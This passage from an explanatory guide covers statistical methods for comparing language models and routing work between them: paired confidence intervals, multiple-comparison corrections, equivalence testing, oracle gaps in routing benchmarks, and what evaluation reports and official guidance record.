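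The Bayesian paired method is a good choice for a comparison on 30 tasks, and the usual paired interval is reasonable for 500 unrelated tasks. Between about 100 and 300 tasks, evaluators can calculate both and treat the result as undecided if the two methods disagree. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

Arawjo warns that when a judge model grades the outputs, a slight bias towards one system can produce a statistically significant difference where none exists, even if the judge agrees closely with people overall. His software corrects the comparison using a smaller set of human scores.

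### Overlapping intervals and non-significant results

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean there is no difference. In the 500-task example, A's interval runs from 58% to 64% and B's from 55% to 61%. These overlap by 3 points, yet the paired difference is significant. A would have to lead by 6.1 points for the intervals not to overlap, but a lead of 2.9 points is enough for significance in the paired analysis.

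*ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, avoids strong claims about small differences whose intervals overlap. This is a safe way to avoid false claims, but it will miss many real differences.

Charts that show one standard error on each side of a score can make a difference look significant when it isn't. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the bars stop overlapping at a gap of 2 standard errors, but the gap has to reach 2.8 to be significant. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends showing 95% intervals instead. With either kind of bar, readers still need an interval for the difference itself.

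A non-significant difference does not prove that the models are equal. If A had led by the same 3.0 points after only one trial per task, the paired interval would have run from −2.2 to 8.2. That result would be compatible both with equal models and with an 8-point lead for A.

### Many comparisons and ranks

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false positive to 5% for one comparison planned in advance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly is about 60%. Evaluators who choose the pair with the largest gap and test it as if they had planned that comparison will often report a difference that isn't there.

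The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs the level becomes 0.05/45, or 0.0011, and in the 500-task example a lead must reach 4.8 points instead of 2.9 to be significant. A's 3.0-point lead over B would be significant if the evaluators had planned only that comparison, but not if they chose it from the 45.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For three comparisons with p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.043, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. Bonferroni uses 0.017 for all three, so only the smallest would be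 significant. Arawjo points out that Bonferroni is especially conservative when the comparisons share the same tasks, as they usually do in an evaluation.

When correcting for multiple comparisons, evaluators have to count every comparison they considered, including those on other benchmarks, prompts or subsets of tasks. If they tried 20 subsets and report only the one where A wins, they need to correct for all 20.

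Rankings have the same uncertainty. Suppose five models score 61.0%, 60.4%, 59.7%, 59.0% and 58.0% in the same design. Only the top and bottom models are more than 2.9 points apart, so the first-place model may not be better than the fourth. After a correction for comparing all ten pairs, even the top and bottom models are indistinguishable. Arawjo's software puts models in the same "rank band" when the data can't distinguish them.

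*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that compress a model to reduce the memory it needs. Both use a small sample of text to calibrate the compression. Changing only this sample reversed the ranking of the two methods in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that two models are about equally good, evaluators first have to choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that model A is better by at least the margin and one against the possibility that model B is. With each test at the 5% level, the models pass if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between minus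 the margin and plus the margin.

A non-inferiority test is one-sided. The company in the earlier example would save money by using B if B were less than 4 points worse than A. It doesn't need to rule out that B is better, so it needs only the upper end of the 90% interval for A's lead to be below 4.

The table applies a 4-point margin to several possible results, all with five trials per task and the same variances.

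| Tasks | A's lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.0 | 0.1 to 5.9 | 0.6 to 5.4 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 | −0.4 to 4.4 | No | No |
| 500 | 0.5 | −2.4 to 3.4 | −1.9 to 2.9 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes | Yes |

When A leads by 2 points on 500 tasks, the evaluation is too small to show either that A is better or that the models are equivalent. The true difference could be zero or more than 4 points. The 90% interval extends to 4.4 points, so the company can't conclude that B is good enough either.

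With 2,000 tasks, the same lead is both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found this pattern when comparing each model's scores in the two languages. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin is generous, and someone choosing a model for Korean users might care about a loss of 5 points.

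A smaller margin requires more tasks. With a 2-point margin, the 500-task design could never show equivalence, because its 90% interval extends 2.4 points on each side of the observed difference. The evaluators would need about 2,360 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal models are within 2 points of each other.

Singh reports an undecided comparison between GPTQ and AWQ. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, they differed by 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from −2.24 to 1.34. This doesn't show a difference, and Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. That is too few for the 80% power he intends, because his formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,780 problems.

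The gap between the two compressed models is small even though their results differed on 17.7% of the problems, because almost as many differences went in one direction as in the other. Models with equivalent average scores may therefore fail on different tasks, which matters to a user who depends on particular ones.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None included a numerical margin set in advance. Without one, readers have no standard to check the claims against, though Singh doesn't call them false and his sample is small.

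Evaluators should choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, used a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons passed, but the study labels the result exploratory. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance. One comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6, passed only at 7 points, so the study reports "near-parity" instead of a match.

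Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For A's 3.0-point lead, that margin is 5.4 points, the endpoint of the 90% interval that is farther from zero. Readers can then compare the margin with the largest difference they would accept.

Equivalence tests need the same correction for related tasks as tests for a difference. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested whether temperature 0 and the default temperature gave equivalent scores. It acknowledges that it treated translations of the same English sentence as independent when it pooled the translation results. If those results are correlated, the interval is too narrow, which makes it too easy to conclude that the two settings are equivalent.

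## When a sweep can decide which model gets which work

A sweep is an evaluation of many models or settings on the same tasks. Companies often run one to decide on routing, which means choosing which model or setting handles each request. The result is usually a table with a row for each model and a column for each kind of work. Every column has a highest score even when all the models are equally good, so the highest score alone isn't enough reason to send that kind of work to the model that got it.

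### Less data for each decision

A company can use one model for everything, assign a model to each type of task (such as coding or customer emails), or choose a model for each request. The last option requires a router, a program that reads each request and picks a model for it.

Finer choices leave less data for each decision. The table uses the earlier 500-task plan, with the tasks split evenly across ten types. The last row is approximate because it rests on few trials.

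| Choice | Tasks per decision | Minimum detectable difference, one trial per task | Minimum detectable difference, five trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 500 | 7.4 points | 4.2 points |
| One model per task type | 50 | 23 points | 13 points |
| One model per request | 1 | More than 100 points | 69 points |

Routers can learn from similar past requests. A nearest-neighbour router, for example, finds the past requests most like the new one and picks the model that did best on them. If it uses 20 past requests with one trial each, it can reliably detect only differences of about 37 points or more between two models.

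This may help explain why elaborate routers do little better than simple ones. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. A nearest-neighbour router came first or second on all five, and the top five routers differed by only 0.22 points on average. The paper concludes that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which model will get a particular request right. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training improved eight of the routers by an average of only 1.24 points.

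### Setup faults that look like specialisms

Evaluators have to check the setup before they look for specialists, because a fault that affects one model on one kind of task makes the other models look like specialists in that task. Suppose A and B can each solve 40 of 50 mathematics tasks, but A writes longer solutions and the token cap cuts off ten of its correct ones. A then scores 60% and B 80%. If the two models tie on everything else, B looks like the mathematics specialist, and a router will learn to send it all the mathematics. Repeating the sweep gives the same result, because the cap cuts off A's solutions every time.

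In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026), which model ranks first depends on how capped and unreadable replies are scored. Lee ran fourteen models twice on 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. When capped and unreadable replies counted as wrong, Claude Opus 5 came first, with 245 questions right in both runs. Leaving out the capped replies removed 14 questions for Qwen3.7 Plus but three for Opus 5, and put Qwen first, with 85.0% to 84.2%. Leaving out the unreadable replies put Gemini 3.7 Flash first.

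A grader can also make models appear to specialise when they don't. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared a judge model's verdicts with exact matching of answers. For large models, the judge's scores were 10 to 24 points lower than exact matching gave on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and 5 to 6 points higher on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A router trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to send large models medical questions but not general-knowledge ones, even if their answers were equally good on both.

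### The lucky winner of a sweep

Suppose evaluators run ten prompts once each on the same model. All ten have a true score of 60%, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 62.3%. If the evaluators test the highest-scoring prompt again, its score will probably fall back to about 60%.

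The more settings the evaluators try, the more luck tends to inflate the winning score. With 50 equally good prompts, the winner's score would be about 3.4 points too high. Averaging nine runs of each of the ten prompts cuts the excess from 2.3 points to 0.8.

A sweep can also miss a setting that really is better. If one of the ten prompts has a true score of 62% and the others 60%, a single run of each will put the best prompt first only about 45% of the time.

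Choosing the best model separately for each task type can inflate the total score, because each choice may favor a model that was only lucky. In Lee's first run, the best single model answered 249 questions correctly, and assigning each task type to its own best model raised this to 268. Lee used the same questions to choose the assignments and to score them. Both of Lee's runs used the same setup with the temperature at 0, yet 5.37% of the results changed between them. If 14 equally good models varied that much, choosing the top scorer for each of the seven task types would beat choosing the top scorer overall by about 8 questions through luck alone.

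That estimate is rough. Lee's models were not equally good, so fewer contests were close enough for luck to decide. However, the estimate includes only prediction noise, and a claim about new questions would also have to allow for data noise. Some of the 19-question gain is probably real, but we can't tell from Lee's results how much would remain on new questions.

Lee's final assignment was more cautious. When one model's lead over another did not hold in both runs, Lee treated the two as tied and chose the cheaper one. This assignment got 262 questions right in both runs at $3.33 per run, compared with 245 at $7.69 for Opus 5. The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, because the total cost of the sweep changed by only 3.8% between runs. The assignment's own cost changed by 14.8%, but that is still far smaller than the saving.

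### Best-of-both scores

Many arguments for routing start from the share of requests that at least one model gets right. This is the score of an oracle, an imaginary router that chooses a model for each request using every model's result on that request.

Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving any request, independently of each other. At least one of them will be right on 75% of requests. But a router has to choose a model before either answers, and both have a 50% chance on every request, so no router can average more than 50%, however well it analyzes the requests.

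The company could reach 75% by calling both models, provided it could recognise a correct answer. Calling A twice would work just as well. The extra 25 points come from having a second attempt, so they aren't evidence that A and B have different strengths.

Models that really do specialise can produce exactly the same scores in a single run. Suppose A and B both always solve one quarter of the requests and always fail another. A alone always solves the third quarter, and B alone always solves the last. Each model again scores 50%, and at least one is right on 75% of requests, but now a router that could recognise the kind of request would reach 75%.

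A second run shows whether the models are specialists or their results are coin tosses. Model A will again solve every request that only it solved the first time if the models are specialists, but only about half of those requests if the results are coin tosses.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) is more optimistic about oracle scores. It studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that choosing the best model for each request would produce 54% fewer errors than using each benchmark's top model at the same cost. Choosing among several runs as well would produce 82% fewer. The paper corrects for the bias that comes from having only a few answers per request, but selection still requires knowing which answers are correct. A company with thorough tests for its code might come close to the 82% reduction, but it is only an upper limit for a company that can't check answers.

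### The 20-point gap in LLMRouterBench

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, collected about 390,000 graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Part of the benchmark compares routers that choose among 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
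| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router tested | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Any model that got the question right (the oracle) | 91.6% |

The best router is about 20 points behind the oracle. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to "model-recall failure", in which only one or a few models get a question right and the router picks none of them. On the 410 test questions that at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Li and colleagues see this as a clear opportunity for better routers.

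*How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Chen, July 2026) offers another explanation for part of the gap. LLMRouterBench has only one answer from each model to each question, generated at a temperature of 0.2, so its oracle gets credit for lucky answers that the model might not repeat.

To estimate how much this matters, Chen ran a new experiment with 11 open models on 500 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, the school problems of GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH-500:

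1. Each model answered each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.2, for 165,000 answers per benchmark.
2. For each question, Chen took the success rate of the model that solved it most often. The average of these rates is the score of a perfect router that has to commit to one model.
3. Chen then calculated how often at least one of the 11 models was right when each answered once. This is the oracle score.
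4. The difference between the oracle and the perfect router is noise that no router can capture. Chen divided it by the whole gap between the oracle and the best single model.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| Perfect router, committed to one model | 98.9% | 83.7% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of the gap that is noise (95% interval) | 12% (6% to 19%) | 36% (31% to 42%) |

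The noise share was 43% on the MATH-500 questions that at most three models got right on a single attempt. These questions resemble the ones where Li and colleagues saw model-recall failure. If 20 models each had a 10% chance of getting a question right, there would be about a 75% chance that one to three of them did. The router would then appear to have missed a specialist, even though no model was better than any other.

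Chen's percentages don't apply directly to LLMRouterBench, which used different models and many subjects besides mathematics. If they did, noise would account for about 3 to 9 of the 23.6 points between its best single model and its oracle. The published data has only one answer per model, so nobody can calculate the true share from it. A revised version of Chen's study reports noise of 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond, instead of giving it as a share of the gap.

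Lu, Zhang and colleagues found less noise in a different pool of nine models. They generated ten answers per question and counted a model as right on a question if most of its answers were correct. This lowered the oracle's accuracy from 82.7% to 81.7% and left about 93% of the gap between it and the best router. But a model that is right six times in ten gets the same label as one that is always right, so some of the remaining gap could still be noise in Chen's sense.

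The gap also depends on how strong the models are. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) repeated the analysis with a pool that included two reasoning models, each with 96.1% accuracy. The noise fell to between 0.2 and 0.6 points, and a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by only about 1.3 points. Calling the best model three times worked practically as well as calling all three models once.

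Most of the gap in these experiments isn't noise, but a router may still be unable to close it. Doing so would require each model's exact chance of success on every question, which a real router can only predict from the text. In LLMRouterBench, even choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight recovers only 22% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. In Lee's first run, choosing by task type recovered 61%. The share that task type explains varies greatly between pools, though part of the difference may come from Lee's small number of questions per type.

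### The Routeability Audit Protocol

In November 2026, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, proposed checking whether a set of tasks and models could show a routing gain at all before comparing routers on it. Their Routeability Audit Protocol has five diagnostics:

- **Headroom:** the gap between the best single model and the oracle.
- **Ties:** how many models share the top score on each request. If most of them do, the choice of model rarely matters.
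- **Predictability:** how well the text of a request predicts which models will do well on it.
- **Gap closure:** the share of the headroom that a router captures on requests it hasn't seen. It is negative if the router does worse than the best single model.
- **Selective routing:** whether it helps to fall back on the best single model when the router is unsure.

The audit covered 66 models on four benchmarks, using 30 splits of the requests into training and test sets. The table shows the results for a basic router. Omni-MATH contains competition mathematics, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions.

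| Benchmark | Best single model | Headroom | Typical share of models tied for best | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 72.2% | 20.0 points | 36% | 8.1% |
| GPQA | 80.3% | 19.3 points | 55% | −13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.3% | 9.1 points | 76% | −14.7% |
| IFEval | 95.1% | At most 4.9 points | 88% | −32.4% |

GPQA and Omni-MATH have almost the same headroom, but the router helped only on Omni-MATH. One reason is that a single model was best on 8.4% of requests in Omni-MATH and on only 1.1% in GPQA. Guessing may be another. GPQA's questions have four options, so if 66 models guessed independently, at least one would almost certainly be right. An oracle score of 99.6% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that some models are specialists.

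Even the gain on Omni-MATH is uncertain. The router beat the best single model by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.5. After correction for nine planned tests, the p-value was 0.09, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the router was better. Using 30 splits of the data doesn't strengthen the result, because the splits reuse the same requests.

Falling back on the best single model when the router was unsure reduced losses on the other three benchmarks but made results worse on Omni-MATH. A fallback rule that works for one kind of request may not work for another.

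Few routing studies report enough to judge whether a gain exceeds the noise. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies and found that only 25% of the empirical ones reported how much results varied between runs with different random seeds. About half of the studies concern routing inside a single model, where a component chooses which part of the network processes each token, so the figure for routing between models could be higher or lower.

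### Gates from setup to fresh confirmation

A sweep has to pass several checks before its results can be used to assign work to models. Each check depends on the ones before it, because a measured specialism means nothing if the setup is faulty, and a specialism within the noise isn't worth confirming. A sweep that fails a check is still useful for less ambitious purposes.

| Gate | What the evaluators need to show | What the sweep is still good for if it fails |
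|---|---|---|
| Setup | They can explain each model's capped, unreadable and crashed trials, and the ranking doesn't depend on how they score them | Finding faults in the harness |
| Noise | Repeated trials can detect the smallest difference that matters, for every separate decision | Eliminating models that are far behind, and planning a larger test |
| Headroom | A perfect router that makes one call per request would gain enough over the best single model to be worth building | Choosing one model for everything |
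| Selection | A routing rule chosen on some of the tasks does better than the best single model on the rest | Suggesting rules to test |
| Fresh confirmation | The chosen rule meets a target set in advance, on new tasks and with all costs included | Choosing between tied options by price |

A company that wants one model for everything can skip the headroom gate. It still needs to confirm the sweep's winner on new tasks, because the winner is often partly lucky, both in its answers and in the choice of tasks. The confirmation can be much smaller than the sweep, since it is a single planned comparison between the winner and the company's current model.

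Before scoring the results, Lee set a headroom gate under which a learned router would be built only if the oracle beat the best single model by at least 5 points. The gap was 9.9 points, or 29 of 294 questions, so the sweep passed the gate. But assigning one model to each task type recovered 21 of those 29 questions, and splitting the types by language recovered two more. A router could then gain only six more questions, so Lee didn't build one.

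The assignment by task type left eight questions unexplained, and seven of them were coding questions. Coding results were also the noisiest in the sweep, with about 12% changing between the two runs, compared with about 4% for the other task types.

The last two gates would have caught several errors that Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, found in the first version of his study. He was testing small, fast models that decide whether a request needs a larger one. In one test, a fast model screened requests so that a larger model had to review only some of them for safety. Li first reported a saving of 23.9%, which fell to 4.3% when he included the cost of the screening.

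Li had also chosen thresholds that would miss 5% of the cases needing the larger model, then tested them on the same cases. When he chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, it missed more than 5% in about half of the splits. In the smaller datasets, the miss rate reached 10% to 17% in the worst 5% of splits.

### Choosing a model today

A company that needs a model today can reasonably choose one without strong evidence, before a sweep has passed every gate. If models A and B cost the same and switching is easy, the company should use whichever scored higher, as long as the setup was sound. Even a lead within the noise is some evidence that the higher-scoring model is better, and if the two are equal, the company loses nothing by choosing it.

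When the options differ in price, the company should compare the costs of being wrong. In the earlier example, it handles 10,000 requests a month, each failure costs $2, and A costs $800 a month more than B. A leads by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 5.9. With that lead, A would prevent 300 failures a month, saving $600, so B is cheaper by $200 a month. The table shows the results at both ends of the interval.

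| A's true lead | Value of the failures A prevents | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $20 | B, by $780 a month |
| 3.0 points | $600 | B, by $200 a month |
| 5.9 points | $1,180 | A, by $380 a month |

B is probably the better choice, although A was significantly more accurate in the same evaluation. If each failure cost $50, a lead of only 0.16 points would cover A's extra cost, and A would probably be the better choice on the same data.

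The company still hasn't shown that B is good enough, because these results fail the non-inferiority test with its 4-point margin. It can start with B but should call the choice provisional. It could keep sending a small share of requests to A and use the results to plan a proper confirmatory test. It should choose those requests at random, because if staff send A the hard ones, A will look worse than it is.

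A company that wants to send only some of its work to a cheaper model needs to apply the margin to that work. Suppose B is 2 points worse than A overall because it is 10 points worse on the fifth of requests that involve refunds and equal on the rest. An overall test with a 4-point margin might pass B, and the company would then send it refund requests that it handles badly.

Testing each task type separately takes far more tasks. With five trials per task and the variances used earlier, if the two models are equally good, the company needs about 425 tasks of each type for an 80% chance of showing that the cheaper one is less than 4 points worse. If the cheaper model is 2 points worse, the company needs about 1,700. For most companies, it makes sense to start with one model for everything and make exceptions only for task types with many requests, serious failures or a large difference between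 models.

### When routing evidence expires

Even a confirmed result applies only to the models, prices and conditions the evaluators tested. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues limit all their findings to one recorded version of their pool of 66 models. In Chen's July study, the noise share on MATH-500 was 36% for all 11 models but 44% for three sizes of the same model, so adding or removing models can change the possible gain from routing.

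Different changes call for different amounts of new work:

| Change | Effect on the evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A provider updates a model in the comparison | The model's old scores no longer describe it | Rerun that model on the same tasks, then compare again |
| A new model comes out | Old comparisons still hold, but the winner may no longer be the best choice | Test the new model against the current choice |
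| A price changes | The scores still hold, but the cost comparison doesn't | Recalculate with the saved scores |
| The harness, prompt or token limit changes | The change may affect some models more than others | Rerun every model that the decision depends on |
| The company's requests change | The tasks may no longer resemble the work | Add new tasks and confirm the choice on them |

A price change alone can reverse a decision. If the extra cost of A fell from $800 a month to $500, A would break even at a lead of 2.5 points instead of 4, so its measured lead of 3.0 points would favor it. Some price changes are predictable. Eight of the 14 list prices in Lee's sweep came with conditions, including introductory rates with known end dates, and Lee recorded these conditions along with the models. Lee also calculated costs from the amounts billed, because neither available price list reproduced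 them.

Speed depends on where the company is as well as on the model. Li first reported that one hosted model was about ten times slower than a model running on his own hardware. The hosted model later took 325 milliseconds to respond from one location and 83 from another, while the local model took 31 milliseconds on one machine and 200 on another. A company that routes work by speed therefore needs to measure response times on its own systems, and to measure again if it moves those systems.

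Evaluators should record an expiry date for each routing decision, along with the versions, prices and settings it was based on. The date should be no later than when the first temporary price ends or the first model in the comparison is due to be withdrawn, whichever is earlier. Because a hosted model can also change without notice, evaluators should rerun a small fixed set of tasks at regular intervals and repeat the full comparison if the scores move by more than the noise floor.

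## Reporting a comparison and judging a published one

Most people who rely on a comparison didn't help run it, so they have to judge it from what the evaluators published, which is often two percentages and a chart. A report with enough information to judge the comparison can fit on one page.

### A sufficient report

The example below describes the earlier comparison, in which A passed 61% of its trials and B passed 58%. The other details are invented.

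| Entry | Example | Doubt if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A fixes more bugs of this kind than B in a single attempt, in this harness | Readers may apply the result to coding in general |
| Systems and dates | A (14 September snapshot) and B (2 August snapshot), each from its developer's own service at high reasoning effort; trials alternated from 2 to 6 November 2026 | A provider may have changed the model behind the name |
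| Task version | Bug-repair set, comparability version 3 | One model may have faced faulty tasks that the maintainers later repaired |
| Rubric and grader | Each task's own tests, grader version 2; no rubric or judge model | One model may have had a stricter grader |
| Harness and limits | Same harness and environment image for both, with exact versions; 60 minutes, 1 million tokens and 8 GB of memory per trial; A reached a limit in 41 trials and B in 38 | A limit may have stopped one model more often |
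| Tasks and trials | 500 tasks, each from a different repository; five trials per task for each model; the score is the average of all trials | The lead may come from one lucky run, or from counting the best of several attempts |
| Exclusions | 12 of 512 tasks, because the reference solution failed before the final runs; 31 trials rerun after harness errors (14 for A, 17 for B); passes that broke the rules counted as failures (6 for A, 4 for B) | The evaluators may have dropped tasks that hurt one model |
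| Paired difference | A leads by 3.0 points, 95% interval 0.1 to 5.9; the only comparison planned | Chance may explain the lead |
| Noise in the interval | Choice of tasks and variation between trials, but not prompt wording or choice of harness | The interval may apply only to these 500 tasks |

Some of these entries are easy to fill in badly. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* calls for the date of the run because providers can change which model a name refers to without notice. It also distinguishes an environment image's tag, a label that maintainers can move to another image, from its digest, a code calculated from the image's contents that changes whenever the contents change. None of the eight agent papers in the audit gave a digest.

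A report also has to state the number of tasks. "We evaluated on the test set" could mean that the evaluators ran only a sample of it, which they often do to save money. Using a subset is reasonable, but readers need to know its size and how the evaluators chose it.

*EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse epigenomic data, handles the trials entry well. Each agent attempts every task three times. The researchers average the three results for each task and calculate the confidence interval from those averages, because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent samples of the benchmark. They also report how often an agent passed at least one attempt, a majority of attempts and all three.

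Readers choosing a product also need to know the cost. None of the eight agent papers in the audit disclosed it, so a reader couldn't tell whether a score came from one attempt or a search through a thousand.

### Reading a bare lead

Suppose a launch announcement reports only that A scored 71% and B scored 69%, from one run each. Readers can still estimate the noise using Wang's rule of thumb, which puts the standard error of the paired difference at about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the average of the two scores, here 0.70. The lead is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 times this standard error.

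| Tasks | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 |
| 500 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 |

A 2-point lead is therefore half the threshold on 500 tasks and less than a quarter of it on 100. Inspect Evals similarly advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise, but the same guide later lowers the limit to one. That is too lax, because two equally good models would differ by more than one standard error about a third of the time.

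The rule of thumb amounts to assuming that the two models get different results on about 105 of the 500 tasks. If the publisher releases task-level results, readers can count these tasks instead. With one trial per task, the standard error of the lead, measured in tasks, is roughly the square root of that count.

Suppose A alone passed 60 tasks and B alone passed 50. The standard error is √110, or about 10.5 tasks, so A's ten-task lead is well within the noise. Two closely related models might disagree less often, with A alone passing 15 tasks and B alone passing 5. The standard error is then √20, or about 4.5 tasks, and the same lead is significant. The headline scores would be 71% and 69% in both cases.

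The rule also helps with real benchmarks. Scale AI and a centre at NIST developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best were about 67% accurate. If each answer counts as right or wrong, two models near the top need to be about 3.8 points apart. A reader who picks the widest gap among all 435 pairs should apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to about 7.4 points.

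These thresholds are only rough estimates of how large a lead chance could produce. The 500-task plan described earlier had more prediction noise than the rule assumes, so a lead there had to reach 5.2 points instead of 4.0. Related tasks would raise the threshold further. The thresholds also don't account for differences between the two tests, such as the task version, grader, harness or time limit. Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the setups match is a separate check.

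Differences in setup can change a score by much more than the threshold. The audit of twelve papers began when its authors found two reports with SWE-bench Verified scores around ten points apart for nominally the same model from the same provider. On 500 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. One report had used the official agent harness and the other a custom one, and the maintainers of the official harness had since changed what its version label referred to. After an afternoon of reading, the authors still weren't sure which score to cite.

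### What publishers report now

Published results usually omit the settings that could explain such a gap. In the large collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric had no recorded temperature and 95.6% had no recorded token limit. For agent benchmarks, every record lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.

Developers' own results had the least detail. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures may understate how much was reported, because the collection relies on converted files and scraped leaderboards, which could miss a setting that a developer described only in the text of a report.

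Three prominent sources of scores in late 2026 each provide different parts of a sufficient report. METR gives 95% intervals and a dated list of updates, Artificial Analysis gives each version of its index a number, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6 Astra's scores by harness and reasoning effort, with the cost of each.

People often leave out these details when they repeat a score, as happened with Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Publishers can make this less likely by putting the most important conditions next to the number, as in "99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness at high effort".

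Task-level data are available for some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The leaderboard data that Wang analysed have only one answer per task, but that is enough to calculate a paired interval. Readers can't calculate one from averages alone, even if the leaderboard's operators have run every model many times.

### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance is voluntary, and it covers what to record better than how to decide between two models. NIST released its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The last of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting.

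According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, the draft covers statistical uncertainty and says evaluators should qualify their claims. The draft also suggests that they consider reporting results for each task as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement, and they run each task five times in their own work. They want this because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. This is a good reason to repeat trials for claims about consistency, but a weaker one for claims only about average scores.

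NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) explains that the usual standard error gives a valid interval for performance on similar questions, but one that is too wide for performance on the benchmark's own questions. NIST therefore wants evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. The last entry in the example report does this in one line.

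*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide mentioned earlier from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the most detailed list of records to keep. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced it in July as the network's first guide. The guide recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, separate logs for any judge model, and a record of the provider, the settings and the exact version of the model and code. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, so that an auditor can see whether the published run was the only final one.

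The guide has gaps that matter for comparisons. It doesn't cover how to interpret results. Many of its practices apply to agents, but it leaves agent-specific problems to other documents. It sets no minimum number of trials and instead recommends that evaluators balance the number against their budget and document it. Its suggested version numbering treats bug fixes as the smallest kind of change, so scores from versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 may not be comparable.

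According to the network's guide, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (the result is sound under the test conditions) and external validity (the result carries over to real use). A comparison that reports only two percentages demonstrates none of these.

Other guidance covers related kinds of study. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a reporting framework for academic studies that test off-the-shelf models, because existing medical frameworks were designed for clinical trials and similar research.

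### The cost of repeated runs

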